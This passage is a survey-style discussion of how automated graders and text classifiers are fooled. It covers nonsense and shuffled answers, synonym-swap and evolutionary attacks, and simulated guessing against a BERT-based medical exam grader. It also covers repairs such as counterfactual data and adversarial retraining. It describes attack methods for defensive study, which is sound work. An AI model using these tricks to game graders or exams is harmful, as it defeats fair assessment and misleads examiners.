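| Filter by perplexity | Stops more than the non-word filter | Stops more than half of real answers |

Removing the vulnerable features left only the answer's length and sequences of two to five words. Random letters contain no such sequences, so they get no credit, but misspelt answers lose most of theirs too. Ding and colleagues give "Pendas are eating bambboo" as an answer that deserves full credit. It shares only one of its three word pairs, "are eating", with the correctly spelt version, and none of its longer sequences. Students with dyslexia or a different first language would probably lose the most. Ding and colleagues warn that a careless choice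 here could discriminate against some groups.

The grammatical features recorded pairs of words and the relation between them, such as "koala" joined to "panda" by a conjunction. Adding them hardly helped, perhaps because the other features stayed in place. The grader still gives marks for the same letter pairs, and a shuffled answer loses at most the credit for its grammar. Adding sequences of word classes, such as a noun followed by a verb, did not help either and made the grader accept more of the nonsense drawn from general English.

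Adversarial training on shuffled answers worked best. The grader received 1,000 shuffled answers as additional examples of wrong answers. Because these contain the same words as correct answers, single words and the letter sequences inside them become less reliable signs of a correct answer, so the grader has to rely more on word sequences. Removing the features has a similar effect, but training can keep whatever weight on spelling still helps with real answers, which may be why it reduced performance on them less.

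The test was also fairer than Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment with spam, which had no held-out attack. Ding and colleagues trained the grader on one kind of generated answer and tested it on all the others, so most of the attacks in the test were held out. Training on shuffled answers improved average rejection across the whole set. However, the retrained grader still accepted some nonsense, and all of the attacks were mechanical. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) applies adversarial training to a medical exam grader, using simulations closer to what examinees do when they don't know an answer.

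A spell-checking filter can catch strings of random letters, but random words, noun lists and shuffled answers pass because they consist of real words. The filter also stopped 3.6% of genuine answers, which is surprisingly many given that Ding and colleagues set the threshold at a non-word rate of 86%. They chose that threshold to give the best results on the same answers they reported on.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The version here used single words and ignored their order:

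perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the fraction of all words in the training answers that match the answer's i-th word. If a word never occurred in training, its fraction is zero and the answer's perplexity is infinite. The filter rejected every such answer, so it stopped more than half of the real answers, each because of as little as one misspelling or unusual word. Adding a small count to every word, as naive Bayes does, would have kept the perplexity finite. Shuffling an answer's words does not change its perplexity.

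Whether a filter is worth having depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are nonsense and the filter catches them all. If its false alarm rate is 3.6%, a teacher would also have to read about 356 genuine answers, which is manageable. If the rate is 50%, the teacher would have to read 4,950, and the grader would be of little use.

### What newer graders accept

Neural language models have since replaced both of these designs in most research on short-answer grading, so the exact rejection rates are now mainly of historical interest. The early language-model graders still had some of the same weaknesses. Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (*Fooling it*, 2020) asked students on a university course to find answers that a BERT-based grader would misjudge. The students saw only the grader's verdicts. One question asked why a seed's root grows first, and the expected answer was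 that the root takes up water for the plant. The grader accepted "plant water" and "Because Chewbacca eats plant water", but rejected "Because the seed needs liquid".

The grader accepted 44 (13.4%) of the 328 answers that the students considered incorrect. Filighera and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because students tended to stop once they had found a trick that worked. The grader also rejected half of the answers that the students considered correct. Nobody outside the group of students appears to have checked these judgments.

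Length was a more serious weakness in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. In *A Transformer for SAG* (2022), Willms and Padó trained it to grade answers from two collections of science questions, then gave it random strings of words from the same subjects. It rejected more than 95% of the short strings, but only 43% of the long ones in one collection and 33% in the other. Correct answers in the training data were somewhat longer than incorrect ones, with a median of 54 characters against 41 in the first collection, and the grader had evidently learned to treat length as a sign of correctness.

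A single set of questions can't show how well a grader tolerates damaged text, because the effect of the damage varies between sets. When Willms and Padó shuffled the words in correct answers to questions from RoBERTa's training data, the share it accepted fell from 89% to 59% in the first collection, but only from 75% to 70% in the second. They suggest that word order mattered more in the first because many of its questions were about electrical circuits, where the answer depends on what is connected to what. They did not ask human markers which shuffled answers deserved credit. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found a similar dependence on the test in large language models that judge how one sentence relates to another. With all nouns removed, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on one test and only 14% to 29%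 on another.

Current language models are much better at recovering the meaning of misspelt text. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scorer for short responses about handling difficult situations at work or in study. GPT-5 models identify features of each response, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The 545 test responses averaged 3.11 before any changes. Random errors in 30% of the characters, enough to turn "results indicate" into "esflts indicape", lowered the average only to 2.98. Errors in 50%, which left the text close to random letters, lowered it to 1.70. Repeating the whole response lowered the average to 2.82, whereas repetition had raised scores on Ravindran and Choi's essay scorer.

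This is a better compromise than any of Ding and colleagues' repairs, because the scorer tolerates severe misspelling but still gives low marks to near-gibberish. However, the evidence covers one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. They did not try keyword lists. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average score by 0.17 points. Good responses to the wrong question did not always get the lowest score, averaging 2.38 when the two questions tested the same skill and 1.69 when they tested different ones.

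Some language-model graders are less tolerant. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), typing errors and irrelevant inserted words reduced a grader's accuracy, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. But some replacements changed the answer's meaning, so the grader may have been right to reject those answers.

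## Film reviews rewritten to expose what a classifier learned

This case uses the labels positive and negative instead of strong and weak. It is relevant because researchers examined a classifier's word weights before and after repairing its training data, so they could see how the repair affected each word's weight as well as the error rate.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews so that each expressed the opposite opinion. They used the rewritten reviews first to test classifiers and then to train them.

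### Reversing a review with as few changes as possible

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from a collection of IMDb film reviews. They left out the longest fifth of the collection to keep the editing manageable. For each review, they asked two online workers to revise the text so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They read every revision, rejected about 2%, and then picked one revision of each review at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

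Some editors replaced adjectives, such as "captivating" with "mind numbing", or changed a rating of 3 out of 10 to an 8. Others added sarcastic asides, or changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". There is usually more than one way to reverse a review with few changes, and two editors working on the same review seldom changed the same words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed, and the overlap was smaller in longer reviews.

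### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

The two word-counting classifiers were a support vector machine and naive Bayes. The table shows the percentage of test reviews that each classified correctly.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine, original test | Support vector machine, revised test | Naive Bayes, original test | Naive Bayes, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
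| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 50.9 | 88.7 |
| 1,707 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| About 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 85.2 | 48.4 |

The support vector machine responded to many of the edits, but the unedited words often outweighed them. Its accuracy on the revised reviews was 51%, about the same as guessing. A classifier that ignored the edits would have given both versions of a review the same label, so if it was right about 80% of the originals, it would have been right about only 20% of the revisions.

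Collecting more ordinary reviews helped little. With eleven times as many originals, the support vector machine improved from 51.0% to 60.9% on the revised test, and naive Bayes got worse. Training on 1,707 originals and 1,707 revisions raised the support vector machine to 87.3% and naive Bayes to 91.2%. Both classifiers still ignored word order, so most of the original errors came from the training data rather than from how the classifiers represented text.

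The last row shows that the proportions matter. When originals outnumbered revisions eleven to one, the revisions still helped the support vector machine but did little for naive Bayes. This is probably because naive Bayes uses word counts, which come mostly from the originals, while a support vector machine depends mostly on the examples that are hardest to separate.

The same pool of editors wrote the training and test revisions under the same instructions, so the revised test was not a held-out attack. Some of the improvement may come from learning the editors' habits. Naive Bayes distinguished originals from revisions with 69.2% accuracy and BERT with 77.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

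### The words that lost their weight

Before the repair, the linear classifiers gave high weights to many words that express no opinion. "Romantic", "life", "both", "lives" and "my" counted towards a positive label, and "horror", "script", "minutes", "jesus" and "your" towards a negative one. After the classifiers were trained on originals and revisions together, these words no longer predicted the label.

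Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and "horror" appears in 60 negative reviews and 30 positive ones. Ignoring the small invented counts, its naive Bayes weight is the natural logarithm of 30/60, or −0.69. If the editors leave the word alone, it appears in 60 positive revisions and 30 negative ones, and its weight becomes +0.69. In the combined data, the word appears 90 times under each label, so its weight is zero. Training on the revisions alone therefore reverses the shortcut instead of removing it, which helps explain why those classifiers did so badly on the originals.

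Words that carry the opinion, by contrast, keep their weight. "Great" was among the words that editors most often deleted from positive reviews and inserted into negative ones, so it goes with the positive label in both the original and the rewritten reviews.

Editors did change at least one of the words that lost their weight, although Kaushik and colleagues say they never did. "Even" is on their list of such words and is also among the most frequent deletions and insertions. A word can lose its weight if the edits happen to balance it, as well as if nobody edits it.

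In another test, the classifiers were trained on the original training reviews with the edited passages deleted. The support vector machine still classified 57.8% of complete original reviews correctly, and naive Bayes 59.1%. The words that editors saw no need to change therefore contained some information about the label.

Reviews and posts that nobody had revised provide better evidence that the repair was useful. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the mixed film reviews with ones trained on about the same number of original reviews.

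| Test | Support vector machine, originals only | Support vector machine, mixed | Naive Bayes, originals only | Naive Bayes, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 66.9 | 82.6 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 89.6 |

Associating horror films with bad reviews doesn't help a classifier judge reviews of kitchen appliances, so losing that association does no harm there. BERT also improved on all three tests, by about four to five points.

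### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

Synonym substitution keeps the correct label the same, so it tests whether a classifier wrongly changes its label. In their work on essay scorers, Singla and colleagues called this mistake oversensitivity and the opposite mistake, which counterfactual revision tests for, overstability.

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) describes an early version of this attack. For every word in a text, a program finds the 15 nearest words in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together. It tries each replacement, keeps the one that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong label, then repeats the process. It stops when the score is far enough over the threshold or when it has replaced half the words. A language model rules out replacements that make the text much less probable. The attacker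 needs access to the classifier's scores, not just its labels.

In the paper's results, naive Bayes, the only linear classifier tested, was more affected than the neural networks, and the discussion section also describes linear models as more affected. The abstract describes them as less affected, which would be a point in favour of word counting if it were true.

| Classifier | Yelp reviews, before | Yelp reviews, after | Fake news, before | Fake news, after |
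|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87.9 | 9.0 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
| Recurrent network | 95.3 | 24.0 | 93.0 | 37.0 |
| Word-based convolutional network | 94.9 | 39.0 | 96.0 | 71.0 |
| Letter-based convolutional network | 95.1 | 53.0 | 93.4 | 11.0 |

Replacing words at random lowered naive Bayes's accuracy on the Yelp reviews only slightly, to 86.8%. The attack works because the program picks replacements whose weights push the classifier toward the wrong label. Naive Bayes can give words as similar as "definitely" and "certainly" different weights, either by chance in the training data or because people use them differently. In one restaurant review, changing "garbage" to "junk" and the name "Roberto" to "Enrico" cut the probability of a negative label from 90% to 18%.

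Some replacements were not synonyms, as when "worst" became "largest" in a complaint about a Thai restaurant. To check the labels, human raters classified 100 Yelp reviews before and after an attack on the recurrent network. Their accuracy was 93% on the original reviews and 87% on the altered ones. Most of those altered reviews evidently kept their meaning, but the raters did not judge the reviews that fooled naive Bayes.

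Newer attacks search more widely. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations. Each candidate is a list of word replacements. The program favours candidates that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, combines the replacements of two candidates to make a new one, and adds further replacements that suit the surrounding words. Changing several words at once can bring the classifier closer to a mistake even when no single change would.

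They attacked three neural classifiers with film reviews that averaged only 20 words.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8% | 5.8% | 21.4% |
| Recurrent network | 77.9% | 7.0% | 20.4% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

That is about four words per review. The better of two earlier attacks left accuracies between 25% and 36%, but changed only 12% to 14% of the words. On longer news items, the new attack changed 12% to 13% of the words and was much less effective, leaving BERT's accuracy at 73.2%.

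Singh and colleagues used a program to measure how similar the rewritten reviews were in meaning to the originals, and reported no human judgments of the labels. This is a serious gap because changing four words in twenty can easily change what a review says. One of their examples turns "over the screen" into "over per screen", which is clumsy but doesn't change the meaning. The three classifiers they tested are all old designs and none of them counts words, so the results don't settle how word counters compare with current language models.

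### A classifier shown half of each example

The association between horror and bad reviews came from film reviewers' opinions. People who write examples for a dataset can also create shortcuts through their habits, and researchers call these shortcuts annotation artifacts.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found clues to the correct label in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Workers had read a photo caption and written three sentences: one that had to be true given the caption, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A program trained on the pairs should learn to compare the two sentences, but when fastText was given only the worker's sentence, it still chose the correct label 67.0% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, fastText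 scored about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

The giveaway words suggest how the workers saved effort. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or described somebody as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of falsehood, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. To write a true sentence, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Sentences that might be true tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a detail. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of a true sentence was about "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of a true sentence.

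Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into pairs that fastText had classified correctly from one sentence and pairs it had misclassified. Three neural networks that saw both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the first group and 69% to 73% on the second. This suggests that the networks used the same giveaways as fastText, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

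The problem extends beyond photo captions. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) repeated the test on clinical sentences, and fastText scored 62.6% against a baseline of 33.3%. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT and two similar models did no better than the baseline on MultiNLI when researchers removed the first sentence only for the test. This doesn't rule out that the models use giveaways when both sentences are present, because a model trained on sentence pairs may behave oddly when one is missing.

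Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If a designer deletes every false sentence containing "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is true or might be true. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels instead. Kaushik and colleagues did something similar. They also had workers edit SNLI pairs, so the same second sentence appeared with different first sentences and different labels. A network that saw only the second sentence scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on a same-sized mixture of original and revised pairs.

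### Contrast sets

An ordinary test set usually has the same shortcuts as the training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) therefore propose, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, that dataset designers edit some of their own test examples. Each example and its edited versions form a contrast set. As in Kaushik and colleagues' revisions, the edits are small and usually change the correct label, but experts write them instead of online workers, and they are for testing rather than training.

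A classifier passes a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly. Random guessing would therefore pass a pair with opposite labels a quarter of the time. A bag-of-words classifier would never pass such a pair if the two texts differed only in word order.

The experts write their edits without consulting a classifier, so the test isn't tailored to one program's weaknesses, unlike tests made by people who attack a classifier over repeated rounds. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that accuracy fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce 1,000 examples in about a week. Failing a contrast set shows that a classifier has the wrong rule near those examples, but a classifier with a wrong rule can still pass because no set can include every possible edit.

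### Should any single word predict the label?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue more radically that no word should predict the label by itself in a proper test of language understanding.

Their argument starts from the fact that context can change or reverse what any word contributes. A review can contain "amazing" in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a description of what the film should have been. A competent reader knows this and does not decide from the word alone. So a program that relies on the word has learned how often people use it in certain kinds of review, which is different from learning how words combine into meanings. To test for the second ability, designers have to remove the first source of information. With two labels, every word should appear equally often under each:

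P(positive | the text contains word i) = 0.5 for every i

This is a standard for testing understanding. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is a useful clue if the aim is only to classify ordinary reviews accurately.

They also show why large datasets are unlikely to meet the standard. Suppose a writer discards a proportion r of the negative examples containing "amazing" because they sound unnatural. The share of the remaining "amazing" examples labelled positive is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, and collecting more examples from the same writer does not bring it closer to one half.

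More examples do make the imbalance easier to detect. If a word appears in n texts and a share p of them are positive, the test statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25/n)

A word that is positive 55% of the time has a z of 1 if it appears in 100 texts, which could easily be chance, and a z of 10 if it appears in 10,000. Gardner and colleagues applied the three-label version to SNLI, with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. They found far more imbalanced words than earlier studies had, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to".

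A network trained on SNLI had learned these small imbalances. When Gardner and colleagues gave it single words, its predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They caution that a one-word input is unnatural and that the network might treat the same word differently in a sentence.

If a dataset meets this standard, so that every word is equally common under both labels, naive Bayes gives every word a weight of zero. Logistic regression does too, because when all the weights are zero, the errors on texts containing any given word cancel out, and no other weights fit better. Such a dataset can show whether a program does more than add up single words, but training on it can't fix a program that only adds them up.

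### The case for words that carry meaning

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the proposal treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review in "the pizza was amazing". We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but we can't easily imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The association with "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data.

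Eisenstein used an invented grammar to work out what a fully balanced dataset would require. Half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones would have to contain negation, so half of all praise would take a form like "the pizza wasn't disappointing", which is not how people write.

Balancing a dataset also does not identify the words that matter. In that balanced dataset, "delicious" does not predict the label by itself, yet swapping it for "disappointing" reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that designers need knowledge of the task to decide which associations are harmful. For film reviews, they might decide that the actors' names should make no difference. In counterfactual revision, the editors supply this kind of knowledge. Their revisions balance "horror", which they leave alone, but not "great", which they add and remove, so the combined film reviews do not meet the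 standard in *Competency Problems*.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a different difficulty. In their example of four training texts, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once under each label, but a program can still memorise the word pairs. It will then be misled by "not very good", which contains the positive pair "very good". Designers could also balance the pairs, and then longer sequences, but balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

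They also argue that default meanings are useful when context is missing. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume this. A dataset that balanced happy and unhappy recipients would keep a program from learning that assumption. Gardner and colleagues could reply that their standard is meant to test whether a program uses context, but that reply is weaker if designers also train on the balanced data.

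### Why revised data may not help on new texts

Gardner and colleagues' analysis of edits helps explain what counterfactual revision can correct. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they prove that a set of edited texts is balanced if half of the edits change the label, whichever words they alter. Suppose "horror" is negative in 60% of the originals. If every edit reverses the label and leaves "horror" in place, the word is positive in 60% of the edited texts, which is just as unbalanced. If only half of the edits reverse the label, the word is positive in 50% of the edited texts.

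Their measurements fit this. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label a little under half the time for the typical word, and almost all the imbalances disappeared. In the IMDb contrast set, edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals. This doesn't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' results, because they trained on originals and revisions together, where the opposite imbalances cancel. But the revised reviews alone are not a clean dataset.

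Even the combined data does not always produce a better classifier. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding revised sentence pairs improved results on new kinds of text only as much as adding a similar number of unrevised pairs did. The improvement accompanied a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. The revised pairs could also make models less robust on specially written test examples. If a revision takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for revisions as training data.

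Kaushik and colleagues' own results for sentence pairs are also less encouraging than those for film reviews. BERT trained on 8,300 mixed pairs beat BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs by 20 points when the first sentence had been revised, but it did about four points worse on ordinary pairs. Revision may have worked better for reviews because the opinions in them often depend on a fairly small group of words, such as "great" and "worst", which editors change again and again. Two sentences can contradict each other in many more ways.

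Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer two explanations for the mixed results and trace both to a lack of variety in the edits. One is that editors leave some useful features unchanged, which may prevent the classifier from learning them. An edit from the film reviews shows how this could happen. The original sentence admitted that there was little action but praised the ending as "shocking". The editor made the sentence negative by inserting a remark about having no reason to keep watching, and left "shocking" in place. Although "shocking" helped to express the original opinion, it now appears under both labels and loses weight, as "horror" does.

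The other explanation is that revision can strengthen a shortcut already in the data. For example, if false sentences contain "not" more often than true ones, and editors make sentences false by adding "not", their edits will strengthen the association.

Larger and more varied edits are one possible remedy. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write looser revisions that reversed a review's opinion but could change much more of its text. Training with these revisions improved classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of review, and in some settings it worked better than training with human revisions. But a looser revision shares fewer words with its original, so fewer shortcuts cancel out.

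*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney et al., 2020) changes the training method instead. Ordinary training treats an original and its revision as two unrelated examples. The new method also uses the difference between them by encouraging the classifier's score to change most in the direction that leads from one to the other. Teney and colleagues report better results on unfamiliar test data. In a linear classifier, the weights give the direction in which the score changes most, so the method would push the weights of words shared by both versions towards zero. This would remove "horror" without relying on the counts to cancel, but it would also penalise "shocking" in the example above.

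## A medical exam grader retrained on simulated guessing

Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tested a medical exam grader against simulated guessing in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, a 2025 study by Kennesaw State University and the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME). In one experiment, they retrained the grader on two kinds of guessing and tested it on a third. Kaushik and colleagues did not test their repaired film-review classifiers on a held-out attack like this.

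The exam describes a patient and asks a short question. In one example, a healthy 26-year-old man develops tingling in his fingers and toes and increasing weakness in his legs, two weeks after a respiratory infection. The correct diagnoses include "Guillain-Barré syndrome" and "acute immune-mediated polyneuropathy", which have no words in common. A word counter would have to learn each name separately. The NBME's grader, ACTA, instead compares representations of what the answers mean.

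### How the grader matches answers

The grader, which Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023) describe in *ACTA*, uses sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ACTA compares a new answer with every human-scored answer to the same question and copies the label of the most similar one. If none is similar enough, ACTA leaves the new answer to a human rater. The paper's main tests required a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

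The developers first adjust sentence-BERT using pairs of scored answers to the same question. If d is 1 minus the similarity of a pair, training tries to minimise

loss = d² when the labels match

loss = (0.5 − d)² when the labels differ and d is below 0.5, otherwise 0

At a distance of 0.3, for example, a pair of correct answers adds 0.09 to the loss, while a correct answer paired with an incorrect one adds 0.04. Training therefore pulls correct answers together and pushes incorrect ones away from them. It also pulls incorrect answers towards each other, even if they are wrong in unrelated ways.

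On one set of about 2,500 test answers, ACTA left 172 for human raters with the adjustment and 684 without it. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.65 left at most one answer unscored, and F1, the combined measure used in the phishing tests, stayed above 0.93. But all the test answers came from students trying to answer the question. A lower threshold also makes ACTA label answers that don't closely resemble anything in its collection, and those may include attempts to trick it.

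### Three ways to guess

According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, an earlier NBME study had already fooled a grader of this type. *The vulnerability of AI-based scoring systems to gaming strategies* (Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues, 2025) tested six tricks. Five used only the patient's description: random words, consecutive words, medical terms, keywords picked by an expert, and a summary written by GPT-3.5. These succeeded 6% to 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers with only one correct, succeeded 57% of the time.

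The later study grouped these tricks into three strategies. It used 71 questions with 36,735 real answers from 24,235 examinees. The examples in this table are invented.

| Strategy | Example for the patient with tingling fingers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | tingling weakness infection reflexes | 14,657 |
| Summary of the case | Young man with weak legs after an infection | 573 |
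| Mixed answer, one diagnosis right and the rest wrong | Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis | 584 |

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues labelled all of these answers incorrect without having anyone read them individually. Three exactly matched real correct answers, too few to affect the results.

They trained ACTA on 70% of the real answers and tested it on the rest, where it had an F1 of 0.98. It still accepted 6.1% of the answers made from question words, 18.9% of the summaries and 43.5% of the mixed answers. Pooling all the simulated answers would have given a rate of about 8%, because over nine tenths of them were made from question words. The risk also varied between questions. In plots of the answers, the simulated ones overlapped heavily with the correct ones for one question but were mostly separate for another.

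At ACTA's rate of 43.5%, listing answers is not always better than picking one. If an examinee has narrowed the diagnosis to two equally likely diseases, picking one gives about a 50% chance of a mark, so listing both would be slightly worse at ACTA's rate and slightly better at Baldwin and colleagues' 57%. With three equally likely diseases, picking one gives only a 33% chance, so listing all three would be better at either rate, if the rates held for longer lists.

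### Leaving one strategy out of the retraining

In one retraining experiment, Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues included 70% of the simulated answers from every strategy in the grader's training data and tested it on the remaining 30%. In the other, they trained the grader on two strategies and tested it on the third, holding out each strategy once. The table shows ACTA's false accept rates.

| Strategy tested | Before retraining | All strategies in training | Tested strategy held out |
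|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Mixed answer | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three strategies reduced every rate, but a grader could do well on that test by copying the label of the most similar training answer. The same procedure produced the simulated answers in the training and test sets, and nothing suggests that the test used new questions. If the training data labels "Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis" incorrect, ACTA can reject "Guillain-Barré syndrome, multiple sclerosis" because the two are so similar, without having learned anything general about mixed answers.

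The held-out test removes that help, so it better indicates how the grader would handle a trick its designers had not thought of. In this test, summaries and mixed answers fooled ACTA much less often than before, but question words fooled it slightly more often. Ding and colleagues had retrained on shuffled answers and also tested on other kinds of nonsense. That retraining similarly helped on average but did not stop every nonsense answer.

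Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues' table does not support their claim that strong adversarial examples, those that fool the grader most often, make better training material than weak ones. The largest improvement, from 43.5% to 6.7%, came from training on the two weaker strategies. Training on the two stronger ones, summaries and mixed answers, did not help the grader against question words.

The amount of training data may explain this better. The grader was trained on at most 1,157 simulated answers when question words were the held-out strategy, but could have been trained on more than 15,000 when either of the other strategies was held out. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the strategies in the training data from the effect of the number of examples. Using equal numbers of examples from each strategy would have avoided this problem.

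It is also unclear why training on question words and summaries, which seldom name a diagnosis, should make a grader reject mixed answers. Perhaps thousands of additional wrong answers made ACTA less likely to accept anything unusual. If so, it might also reject correct answers in unusual wording, or leave more answers to human raters. The study does not report how often it did either. F1 on real answers remained at 0.98, but a fall from 0.9845 to 0.976 would be hidden by rounding. If about 65% of the real test answers were correct, as in one of Suen and colleagues' datasets, that fall would mean more than 100 extra errors.

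### What three strategies can show about a fourth

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues suggest that what the grader learns from one strategy could carry over to others and protect it against unforeseen tricks. They are more cautious in their error analysis, where they warn that the grader may be overfitting to the tricks it has seen. Their caution seems right, since the grader improved on only two of the three held-out tests.

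The strategies are also closely related. Question words and summaries both restate the patient's description. The same researchers came up with all three strategies and simulated them without collecting examples from real examinees.

An obvious fourth strategy is to give a vague answer that covers the correct one, such as "heart disease" for a particular kind of heart failure. Suen and colleagues had named such generic answers in 2023 as a trick to study next, but the retraining experiments did not include them. Generic answers would have made a better held-out attack because they neither repeat the question nor list alternatives.

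Examinees can also change their methods after a repair. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe a program that looks for memorised material in exam essays, and they stress that such programs need regular updating.

### Combining five models

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also trained four other versions of BERT, which their developers had already trained on medical or scientific text. They combined these models' predictions with ACTA's, either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which gives each model a weight and penalises large weights, much like the penalised logistic regression in the spam experiments.

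| Held-out strategy | ACTA alone | Majority vote | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Summary of the case | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Mixed answer | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

Ridge regression brought the rate for question words below its original 6.1%, which retraining ACTA alone had not done. Neither method helped with mixed answers. The four additional models had accepted 8.0% to 9.3% of those, so they could not help ACTA reject them. The researchers did not report which answers they used to set the regression weights. If those included answers from the held-out strategy, the test was easier than it appears.

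### GPT-4 made different mistakes

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 100 simulated answers from each strategy and 100 real ones. They tried three prompts and reported only the one that worked best, which included the question and the response but no sample answers. GPT-4 accepted 11% of the answers made from question words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers. This order was the reverse of ACTA's before retraining, when it accepted mixed answers most often and answers made from question words least often.

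With only 100 answers per strategy, an observed rate of 11% could reflect a true rate of about 6% to 19%, so GPT-4 may have been no worse than ACTA on question words. On mixed answers, its advantage over the original ACTA is far too large to be due to chance, but its advantage over the retrained ACTA (1% against 4.1%) could be due to chance. GPT-4 classified 93% of the real answers correctly and sometimes rejected correct ones for small spelling mistakes.

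GPT-4's explanations suggest why meaningless words could pass, though a model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of how it reached a verdict. When the words gave no clue to the disease, GPT-4 sometimes worked out the diagnosis itself from the question and then marked the response correct. ACTA could not make this mistake because it only compares answers with other answers.

*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) also found that language models that compare responses with a correct answer were hard to fool by giving several answers at once.

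### When the right answer counts as wrong

A mixed answer contains the correct diagnosis and counts as incorrect only because the NBME's operational guidelines give no credit for a correct answer combined with wrong ones. Under Edgenuity's rule, where one expected keyword could earn full marks, the same answer would count as correct. The original ACTA, which had a false accept rate of 43.5%, would then have a false reject rate of 56.5%, and the retraining that cut false accepts to 4.1% would have raised false rejects to 95.9%.

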